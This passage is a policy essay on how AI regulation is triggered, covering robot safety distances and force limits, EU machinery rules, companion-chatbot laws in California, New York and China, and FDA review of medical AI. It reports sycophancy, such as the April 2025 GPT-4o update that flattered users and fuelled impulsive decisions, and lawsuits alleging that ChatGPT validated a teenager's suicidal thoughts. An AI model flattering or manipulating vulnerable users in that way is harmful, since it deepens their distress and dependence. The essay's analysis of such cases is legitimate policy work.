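| 2 m/s | 1.12 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.12 |

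In all three rows the person's movement accounts for more than half the distance, so the assumed walking speed matters a lot. The speed used, 1.6 metres per second, comes from ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, also applies it to three-dimensional detection zones. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, published by the safety equipment maker Pilz, gives 2 metres per second for upper limbs, which would raise the 1.09-metre distance to 1.25 metres.

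The formula requires the same distance for a robot that plans its own route as for one that follows a fixed program, if both move at the same speed and brake equally well. Autonomy matters only indirectly, when it makes the robot's path impossible to predict. The designer then has to assume that the robot is heading straight for the person.

### Limiting the force of contact

The alternative, power and force limiting, allows the robot to touch people but restricts how hard. ISO distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot can clamp a body part against something, from transient contact, in which the person can recoil.

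The 2016 specification limited the clamping force to 140 newtons on a hand or finger (about the weight of a 14-kilogram load), 220 on a thigh and 65 on the face. The limits doubled for a brief knock to the hand or thigh, but robots were not supposed to strike the face at all.

The specification also limited pressure, based on a pain study at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed on 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt, and the specification set the limit for each area at the 75th percentile of the results. About three quarters of the recorded thresholds were therefore at or below the limit, so a contact that complies can still hurt. The force limits came from a review of earlier research. ISO expected the values to change, and the 2025 edition puts them in an informative, non-binding annex, although its annex on separation distance is binding (ISO, 2025).

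A force limit also implies a speed limit. The specification models the body part as a spring, which gives a maximum speed for a brief collision:

**v = F ÷ √(μk)**

*F* is the permitted force, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *μ* combines the moving masses of the robot (*m*ᵣ) and the body part (*m*ₕ), so that 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ. For the chest, the specification used a force of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kilograms. If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass of 10 kilograms, *μ* is 8 kilograms and the robot may move at about 0.63 metres per second. If the robot's effective mass is 20 kilograms, the limit falls to about 0.48 metres per second. The speed limit depends on the permitted force, the stiffness of the body part and the two masses, so more capable software does not raise it.

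In practice, robots often move more slowly than they need to at a given moment. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, factories typically set one constant speed based on the worst possible collision at that workplace.

These limits make testing fairly simple. An engineer can press the robot against an instrument that imitates the stiffness of a hand or chest and measure the force. Few AI systems have a safety test with such a clear pass mark.

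Contact with people brings robots under the rules, but how strict the rules are depends heavily on how badly a robot could injure someone. The 2025 edition divides robots into two classes and, as ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes, adds a test of the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, describes Class I robots as very weak and posing no significant hazard, and says their control systems face reduced requirements. A weak robot touches people just as directly as a strong one, so contact alone doesn't explain the difference.

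### Where autonomy returns

All this assumes that the safety system works. A laser scanner that stops the robot when anything crosses a line is fairly easy to test, but it also stops the robot for a passing trolley, so engineers would like something more discriminating. The deep-learning framework locates people in the workspace and raises the robot's speed when every part of their bodies is far enough away. If the learned model fails to detect an arm, the robot may speed up when it should slow down.

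The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, lets manufacturers assess most machinery themselves but requires an outside assessor for six categories, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains. Two of the six cover safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", one for safety components sold separately and the other for systems built into a machine. The other four cover more ordinary products, including garage lifts for vehicles.

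The European Commission can add a category to this list only if it finds a serious inherent risk and at least one further problem, such as repeated accidents or a lack of agreed standards. Uncertainty in the methods for assessing the risks of new technology also counts as a further problem, and is probably the best justification for listing learned safety functions. An assessor can work out what a scanner will do from its design, but has to rely much more on a sample of tests to predict what a learned model will do.

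This trigger is much narrower than one based on autonomy. A warehouse robot might use a learned model to choose which parcel to lift and how to grip it, while a conventional scanner stops it if anyone approaches. The robot chooses many of its own actions, but these two categories do not apply because its safety function does not use machine learning. They might well apply to a turntable that makes only one movement, if a learned camera system detects whether a hand is in the way.

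The number of systems the rule covers depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the Regulation does not define. Read narrowly, the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale. Intertek (2025), a testing company, reads it as also covering models that learned only during training. The broader reading fits the reason for the rule better, because a model that has stopped learning can also fail to detect a person in ways its designers did not foresee. However, Intertek has a commercial interest in the broader reading, since it sells the kind of assessment that reading would require.

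Other parts of the Regulation deal with autonomy more directly. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and can operate with varying levels of autonomy, its control system must keep it within a defined task and movement space. The control system must also be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The rule limits which actions the machine can take rather than requiring a person to approve each movement, which seems sensible for a robot that may make thousands of movements an hour.

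The Regulation also requires designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". It does not cover cars, but the phrase fairly describes what the driver of a Level 2 car has to do.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, stopped most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems from applying directly to machinery in July 2026. Without this change, a learned safety component in a machine could have fallen fully under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's requirements for products take effect on the same date, so there will be no gap if the Commission is on time. The Omnibus kept the outside assessment of learned safety functions.

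*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, says manufacturers should not, in principle, need two separate assessments, but that the result depends on what the Commission writes. *AI Omnibus deal*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, criticises the agreement as a rollback of safeguards and notes that it pushes AI in machinery towards sectoral rules. It is too early to say whether protection will be weaker, since the new requirements do not exist yet.

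### Humanoid robots in 2026

Most of these methods assume that a stopped robot is safe, which isn't always true of humanoid robots. An arm bolted to the floor can brake and stay put, but a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright. If an emergency stop cuts that power, a robot 1.7 metres tall could fall on someone about 1.7 metres away, well outside the 1.09 metres in the example.

As of 2026, ISO has no finished standard for industrial robots that balance on legs or wheels, though BSI, the British standards body, says factories and other facilities already use balancing robots. According to BSI, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and the standard for personal care robots does not cover industrial sites. ISO lists a new standard for these industrial robots, ISO 25785-1, as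 a committee draft under review. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is likely around mid-2028.

China has moved faster. According to the trade site Robot Today, China's HEIS 2026 is the only complete national standard written specifically for humanoids, and it certifies the robot's intelligence, whereas North American rules certify the workspace. If that is accurate, China has begun to regulate what the robot can do as well as where it works. That may suit a robot that moves between jobs, because nobody can assess every workspace in advance.

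Safety rules are even harder to set for robots in homes. ISO 10218 does not apply where the public has access, and the Mainz volunteers were healthy adults, so the force limits give little guidance on what is safe for a toddler or a frail grandparent. ISO is updating its separate standard for personal care robots, but IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposal has no limits or test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. Prather adds in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards do not cover emotional influence or untrained users.

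### Could the same approach work for conversation?

Contact works as a trigger in factories because the hazard is physical and local. Only people within reach are in danger, so a sensor can detect the danger before any harm occurs. The harm is also measurable because testers can compare the force of contact with a limit.

Conversation is as easy to detect as contact, but a chatbot can talk to millions of people at once, and any harm may appear weeks later and outside the conversation. Measuring that harm is probably a bigger problem. The Machinery Regulation already requires designers to reduce the psychological stress of working with a machine, but it sets no numerical limit. Volunteers can say within seconds when pressure on a thumb starts to hurt, whereas someone who is becoming dependent on a companion chatbot may not notice for months, or may enjoy it. The experiments on users that Ibrahim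 and colleagues propose are the closest equivalent to the Mainz study.

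## Companion chatbots: rules that follow conversation with people

Despite this problem, lawmakers have begun to regulate AI systems based on whether they converse with people. By September 2026, twelve US states and China had adopted rules for companion chatbots.

The case for closer oversight of companion chatbots starts from the fact that their replies go straight to the user. When a diagnostic system makes a poor suggestion, a doctor can discard it before the patient hears about it. With a chatbot, the only person who can catch an error is the one it may hurt, and that person may be a child or someone in a suicidal crisis.

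Trust can also build over months, which makes users less likely to question a reply. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on children's use of chatbots, cites research by Dohnány and colleagues on how chatbots can reinforce mistaken beliefs. A chatbot that tends to agree affirms the user's belief, the user states it more firmly, and the chatbot adapts to the new message. The researchers call this an "echo chamber of one" because it can cut the user off from people who would disagree.

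Tests that grade single replies miss this kind of gradual harm, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out.

### What the lawsuits allege

The best-known case is *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and gave him advice on methods. Their complaint also says OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but that the conversations continued. OpenAI denies responsibility. It replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards.

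Judge Ethan Schulman of the same court is now hearing 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would exempt the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. As of December 2026, the families still did not know whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible (KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

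State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, filing eight separate but coordinated suits in October 2026 that share long passages (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states accuse ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice and exposing vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers (Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*).

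Chat logs are good evidence of what a chatbot wrote, and some of the exchanges in these complaints are appalling. The logs are much weaker evidence that the chatbot caused a death, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without it. Lawyers also choose the worst conversations, so lawsuits are a poor guide to how common these are.

### How many users are in crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. According to the California committee, OpenAI's data also suggested that roughly 560,000 users a week may show signs of psychosis or mania.

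These counts cannot show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. About a tenth of the world's population uses it every week, so many users will be in crisis whatever it replies. Some may be better off for having talked to it, since users value a companion that is always available and does not judge them.

The estimate does show that even a small failure rate could affect many people. If a model handled 99% of these conversations well and each of the 1.2 million people had one conversation, about 12,000 people a week would still get a bad reply when it could do serious harm. OpenAI said its updated model behaved as intended in 91% of a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Typical conversations are easier, so the real failure rate should be below 9%, but it would have to be far lower for the number of failures to be small.

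### What experiments have found

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial with 981 adults, and Fang, Liu and colleagues published the results in March 2025. The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Each group used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and had personal conversations, impersonal ones or a free choice of topic. The researchers then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

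Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial. This often-quoted result is a correlation, because participants chose how long to chat, and lonely people may chat more. Differences between the randomly assigned groups are better evidence of cause, but they were small and mixed. For example, participants assigned to personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it does not show whether using one is worse than using none.

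In December 2025, Kirk and colleagues reported larger trials, with 3,532 participants, that varied how strongly a model encouraged a relationship with its user. Participants became most attached when the encouragement was moderate, and a month of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological and social health. This weakens the claim that companions relieve loneliness, but it doesn't show that they cause harm.

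The clearest causal evidence of a bad effect concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Stanford researchers reported in *Science* in March 2026 that AI answers endorsed users' conduct 49% more often on average than people did, in comparisons that included deceptive, harmful and illegal conduct. According to the committee's summary, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants surer that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel. People also trusted such models more and wanted to use them again, which gives a company that profits from heavy use a reason not to fix the problem.

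There is good evidence that conversation with a chatbot can change people's judgement and attachment, at least modestly and in the short term. The claim that it causes suicides still rests on individual cases. An experiment to test this would be unethical, so regulators will probably have to act without experimental proof.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned in April 2025 that its release tests did not measure sycophancy. On April 25 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

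That May, OpenAI reported that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often rate agreeable replies highly, and OpenAI believed the new signal had weakened another that had limited sycophancy.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, asked experts to try the model, and compared a small number of users' reactions to it with reactions to the old version. The evaluations looked good and the users seemed to like it. Some of the experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their impression, and it went ahead with the release.

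A larger trial of the same kind would not have helped, because it would have measured whether users were pleased, and sycophancy pleases them. OpenAI needed a different measure and a rule that experts' doubts could stop a release. It has since said it will block launches over problems like sycophancy even when the metrics look good.

A rule based on autonomy would have given OpenAI no reason to examine the update more closely, because the update did not let the model do anything new. But the company already knew that ChatGPT talked directly to hundreds of millions of people, and that knowledge was not enough to determine what to measure.

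### What the twelve US state laws have in common

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the state laws as they stood in September 2026. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

All twelve laws require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI system, as does the EU AI Act. All twelve also require a protocol for detecting when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and referring that person to crisis services. A company usually must have this protocol before it can offer the chatbot in the state. Ten of the laws add protections for minors, such as measures against sexual content and emotional manipulation, and several bar chatbots from posing as mental health professionals.

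The laws differ mostly in scope. Most cover only chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other narrow uses.

These common duties are mainly governance. A provider can meet them with notices, a written protocol and content filters, without having to find out how months of use affect people. Two states require more evidence on suicide risk. Oregon requires clinical expertise to decide how a chatbot should respond to a user who stays suicidal after a referral, and Hawaii requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts.

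### Adam's Law in California

California's second companion chatbot law, SB 1119, goes much further on testing than the first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10, 2026, and it is named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of its duties start on July 1.

The law keeps California's existing definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on what a system can do. The system must have a natural-language interface, give adaptive, human-like responses and be capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, point out that a system can meet this definition even if nobody designed or sold it as a companion, so the law probably covers some general assistants.

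From July 2027, a company must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot that children may use. According to the statute's text, published by CalMatters (2026), the assessment must report the results of evaluations for four kinds of harm to children:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm
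- highly offensive intrusions on privacy
- unlawful discrimination

The company must describe its methods, cite the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and, if it relied only on public benchmarks, explain why. It must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it found.

This improves on notices and protocols, but the company chooses the tests, and the law sets no threshold for emotional harm to a "reasonable child" comparable to the force limits for robots. It also does not require the company to study children's use over time.

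Adam's Law partly makes up for this by limiting exposure. By default, a child's chatbot must not carry over what it learned in earlier conversations, send push notifications, run for more than an hour in one session or exceed two hours in a day. Only a parent can change these settings, although for 16- and 17-year-olds the law allows memory by default if the company has effective safeguards to keep its safety measures from weakening. These limits reduce possible harm without requiring anyone to predict exactly how it would occur. They also address a problem OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

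Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children. These include expressing romantic interest, discouraging breaks, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and flattering the child excessively.

An independent auditor then checks whether the company complies. The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before the company first makes a chatbot publicly available, whichever is later, and audits follow every two years. The company needs a new audit before it releases a substantial modification if it finds in its own risk assessment that the modification will increase the risk to children. The auditor must describe any testing of whether the company's safeguards work. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm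 can sue over certain violations.

Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032. This spares start-ups a heavy cost, but revenue is a poor measure of emotional risk. A small company that sells romantic companions could avoid an audit for years, while a much larger one would have to audit a general assistant that children use mainly for homework.

### New York's barred features

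New York's new law bans certain chatbot behaviours with children outright. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and adds to the state's 2025 law on AI companions.

The New York State Senate bill *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve categories of unsafe features that companies may not provide to minors. Some involve plainly dangerous content, such as promoting self-harm, encouraging secrecy or producing sexually explicit material. Others concern the chatbot's relationship with the user. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or feels emotions, claim a personal or professional relationship with the user, present its output as personal opinion, or engage in flattery or sycophancy. It also may not use personal or health information that the user revealed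 more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

The definition is broader than California's. It covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, whether or not it can sustain a relationship. Companies can avoid the ban by offering a system solely for customer service, or for research, technical help or efficiency, but only if it cannot respond on other topics. A business's internal tools are also exempt.

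The bill requires no risk assessment, audit or test before release. A careful company will still test, because the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The standard is also stricter than California's, which requires reasonable measures to prevent a behaviour. New York's wording covers a feature that produces the barred output "at any point" in an interaction. A language model's behaviour varies, so a company cannot easily guarantee that it will never flatter a teenager.

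### China's assessments before launch and as services grow

China's rules resemble the stages through which California takes a driverless car, with some evidence due before launch and more as use grows. The Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect on July 15, 2026. They cover services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating in order to provide ongoing emotional interaction. (China deals with AI agents in a separate policy.)

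According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must carry out a safety assessment and submit it to the provincial internet regulator before launching such a service or adding such a feature to an existing one. It must repeat this when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, and when new technology significantly changes the service. App stores must check that the assessment is complete before listing a service.

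The assessment has to cover training data, emergency responses and protections for minors and the elderly. It also covers the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. A company doesn't have this usage data before launch, so the second assessment can draw on evidence that the first could not, which is useful for harms that develop slowly. The user thresholds also make sense because a fault that affects one user in 10,000 will affect about ten people a month at 100,000 monthly active users, and many more as the service grows.

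Providers may not excessively cater to users or induce emotional dependence. They must remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to AI, and must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is in danger. They may not offer minors services that simulate a partner or family member. The fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation damages someone's health, but regulators can also order a provider to stop the service. Some major platforms suspended their role-play features while they reviewed the rules, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Li, 2026).

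Human oversight of a conversation can be hard. An earlier draft would have required a person to take over when a user clearly raised self-harm. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly joining a seemingly private conversation could make the crisis worse.

| | Adam's Law | New York's S9051B | China's measures |
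|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a system into scope | Ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Ongoing, adaptive conversation | Ongoing emotional interaction |
| Main exemptions | Customer service, some game characters, workplace and college tools | Customer service and technical help limited to that topic, internal business tools | Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education, research |
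| Assessment before release | Company's own risk assessment; sometimes an audit | None | Safety assessment sent to the regulator |
| Later checks | Audit every two years | Attorney general's enforcement | New assessment at user thresholds; annual review |
| People it protects most | Under-18s | Under-18s | Minors and the elderly |

### The conversations these laws leave out

Direct interaction alone does not trigger these rules. All three regimes exempt a bank's customer service bot, even though it talks to people as directly as a virtual girlfriend does. China also excludes work assistants and educational services, which may talk to the same person every day.

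The possibility of an emotional relationship seems to matter more than conversation itself in these laws, followed by the user's age. Reach also matters. China counts users, and California uses revenue as a rough substitute in determining who needs an audit. Conversation is necessary for this kind of harm, but it serves only as a first filter, followed by signs of severity or vulnerability. This is close to a risk-based approach, even though the most prominent trigger is a chatbot that talks to people.

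The exemptions create a problem because people do not always use a system as its maker describes it. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon whose family is among those suing OpenAI, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The family alleges that the chatbot later became a philosophical mentor to him and romanticised death, Focal News reports. If that is right, a rule that exempted homework assistants by their stated purpose could have missed the danger. New York's approach is better here because it exempts a technical assistant only if it cannot discuss anything else, a restriction on conversation comparable to limiting an agent's action-space.

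Age is also an imperfect guide to who is at risk. The California committee's list of cases includes a 23-year-old in Texas who died by suicide after a four-hour conversation in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. California's crisis protocols apply to adults, but the limits on memory and flattery in Adam's Law are for children. A distressed adult may be at greater risk than a contented 17-year-old. Legislators presumably chose age partly because it is easier to check than distress and because adults have a stronger claim to decide for themselves.

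### Objections and how legislators answered them

Technology companies object that the laws cover general assistants. TechNet, a trade group, argued that rules for all such chatbots must also suit a 17-year-old who uses a productivity tool for school, and that fixed time limits override each company's own assessment of risk. The committee's staff replied that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companions too, because they use emotional language, recall past chats and can be highly sycophantic. The lawsuits support covering general assistants, since most of the deaths on the committee's list involved ChatGPT. TechNet's objection to time limits is stronger, because a fixed limit treats two hours of algebra the same as two hours of romantic conversation.

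Age checks also affect adults. Under Adam's Law, a company must either determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. For apps, the phone or computer's operating system will normally send only an age bracket. Browsers may not send one, and Eichen and Leong note that California's draft rules would then allow facial analysis or government identification, but not a user's own statement of age. New York requires companies to offer at least one method that avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and to delete the information after the check. These measures reduce the loss of privacy, but an adult who refuses every check will still get the children's version.

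The vaguest terms are the hardest to defend. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told the Associated Press that New York's law raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". A tutor chatbot might be offering a personal opinion when it calls one essay opening stronger than another, or flattering the student when it calls the opening excellent. The attorney general can write regulations to settle these questions, but companies have to comply from January.

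California's legislators changed their bill in response to similar complaints. An earlier version banned "excessively sycophantic" replies and defined them by their effect on the user's autonomy, a definition industry groups called subjective. The final law instead refers to excessive praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context", which is clearer but still requires judgement. A more measurable standard could be based on the Stanford study. Testers could give a chatbot and a panel of people the same situations, then compare how often each endorses what the user did.

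Legislators also replaced annual audits with audits every two years and repealed older rules for minors that would have overlapped with the new ones. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2025 because he feared it would amount to banning chatbots for minors.

Some opponents object to the bill on free speech grounds. The committee's staff answered that it mostly targets statements that could bring legal liability if an adult made them to a child. They also cited a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that constitutional protection may weaken when an AI system, rather than a person, makes a choice about content. A chatbot's autonomy could therefore affect whether a state may restrict its output, even where autonomy has little bearing on how much testing the chatbot needs.

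Business groups also asked for time to see whether earlier laws work. The Business Council of New York State noted in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that New York's first companion law had been in force for less than six months. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored the new bill, said that lawmakers had to act to prevent more deaths like Adam Raine's (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*). Waiting for proof would leave children exposed, but the Business Council is right that nobody yet knows which measures help.

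The staggered start dates could provide some of that evidence. New York's ban takes effect six months before most of Adam's Law, and many states have no comparable rules. Researchers could compare dependence, loneliness and crisis referrals among similar teenagers in different states, unless companies apply the strictest rules everywhere.

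## Medical AI: rules that follow intended use

Medical regulators start from a product's intended use, the purpose its maker states in the specifications, instructions and other information. A program that stores blood pressure readings for a doctor could run on the same laptop as one that diagnoses strokes, but a wrong stroke diagnosis can kill someone within hours.

### A grid for grading medical software

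In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, published *Software as a Medical Device*, which covers software that has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a physical device. Its grid categorizes software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role that the software's output plays in care. Category IV software has the greatest potential impact on patients.

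| Patient's condition | Output informs care | Output drives care | Output diagnoses or treats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. A serious condition progresses at a moderate pace and usually leaves the user time to notice a bad recommendation. The software's output informs care if it will not trigger action soon, drives care if it guides the next test or treatment, and diagnoses or treats if a person or a connected device will act on it immediately or soon.

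Three of IMDRF's examples show how the grid works. Software that stores past blood pressure readings for a doctor is in Category I. Software that photographs a skin lesion and tracks its growth, to help a doctor decide whether it is cancer, is in Category III. Software that analyses the lesion and gives the diagnosis itself is in Category IV.

The two skin programs deal with the same disease and differ mainly in whether a person makes the diagnosis. The grid's second axis therefore partly measures autonomy, so risk-based assessment of medical software already takes autonomy into account. But the axis doesn't track autonomy closely, because it reflects how heavily people will rely on an output, whether or not someone approves it first. Stroke software, for example, is in Category IV even though doctors still choose the treatment.

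The grid also takes direct use by lay people into account. If they use software for a serious condition without support from specialised professionals, IMDRF treats the condition as critical, which raises the software's category by one. IMDRF does not apply this rule strictly in its own examples. It places a calculator that tells diabetic patients how much insulin to take in only Category II, perhaps because such patients usually have a doctor.

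IMDRF offers the grid as a shared vocabulary and leaves each country to write its own rules. IMDRF (2025) has since added guidance on linking a program's features to particular risks. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes, with the strictest requirements for Class III.

### IDx-DR: a diagnosis with no clinician reading the image

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI system it had authorised in any field of medicine. IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is a leading cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, so the aim was to screen them at their ordinary clinic. A staff member photographs each retina twice, and the software reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. If so,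 the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. IDx-DR probably falls in Category III on the IMDRF grid, because it diagnoses a serious but usually slow disease.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, on 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who took the photographs had no experience of doing so and received four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider and more detailed images of the same patients, which three experienced readers graded without seeing the software's answers. The maker of IDx-DR paid for the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company until the end.

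The researchers had complete results for 819 people. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease that it flags) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of people without the disease that it clears) was 90.7%.

Both figures beat the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the company had discussed with the FDA, though the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. The formal test was whether sensitivity exceeded 75%, which it clearly did. The software also identified 37 of the 38 people whose sight was in danger. In earlier studies that used the same grading scale, ophthalmologists had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%, although they examined different patients.

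A nearly identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory study. A regulator who relied on that figure would have expected the software to miss 3% of cases, but it missed about 13% in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to novice photographers and partly to a more demanding comparison.

The FDA placed IDx-DR in Class II and attached special conditions. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consultancy's copy of the decision, lists them. Several make up for the absence of a clinician reading the image:

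- The company must measure accuracy under the expected conditions of use, including how much results vary with the operator and the camera.
- It must provide a training programme and test whether the training works.
- It must define in advance which changes to the software could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.
- The label must warn that the software screens only for the named disease and that patients need follow-up care.

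To check consistency, operators photographed 24 people ten times each, using two cameras. For 23 of them, all the results the software returned were the same. The software can also return no result. In the main trial, it rejected the photographs of about 4% of patients as too poor to use, and the label instructs clinics to retest or refer such patients.

The FDA accepted the risk of missed cases partly because retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch what an earlier one missed. In the earlier formula, *c* is above zero because some errors are still caught even though nobody reviews the image. Slow progression is a good reason to allow autonomy here before allowing it in stroke care, but it is less reassuring given how many patients skip their examinations. Still, for someone who would otherwise have no examination, a test that misses one case in eight is a large improvement.

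The software also does not check for some diseases that a specialist might notice. In the trial, IDx-DR did not flag six of the eleven people who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the manufacturer also accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians, and calls this arrangement exceptional. It seems fair, since a clinic that cannot interpret a retinal photograph cannot check the AI's answer.

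### What an assistive tool has to show

Some software helps a radiologist judge whether a lesion on a scan is cancer but leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist. The federal rule for this software, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, also places it in Class II. IDx-DR's greater autonomy changed the evidence the FDA required but did not put it in a higher class.

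| | IDx-DR | Assistive cancer software |
|---|---|---|
| Who interprets the image | The software | A clinician, with the software's help |
| Main evidence | The software's accuracy in expected conditions of use | Better accuracy by clinicians who use it, plus the software's accuracy alone |
| Training for users | A programme, and tests of whether it works | A description of the recommended training |

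The assistive tool faces a harder test in one respect, because its maker has to show that people perform better with it. An accurate tool could fail if clinicians ignore its good advice or follow its bad advice. US rules don't require such a test of a Level 2 car and its driver. The test is easier in another respect, because the rule refers to a test dataset of cases and does not require a trial in working clinics.

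The intended user also matters. In March 2026, the FDA (2026) set special controls for software that helps diagnose skin lesions and limited its use to physicians trained in skin cancer.

Some companies want less review before sale. In October 2025, a manufacturer petitioned the FDA to partly exempt four types of radiology software, including this one, from premarket notification, according to the ACR, the US professional body for radiologists. The exemption would come with added controls, but it would presumably leave hospitals to find more of the problems.

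### Software that a clinician can check

Some clinical software escapes device regulation altogether. In 2016 Congress exempted software that meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

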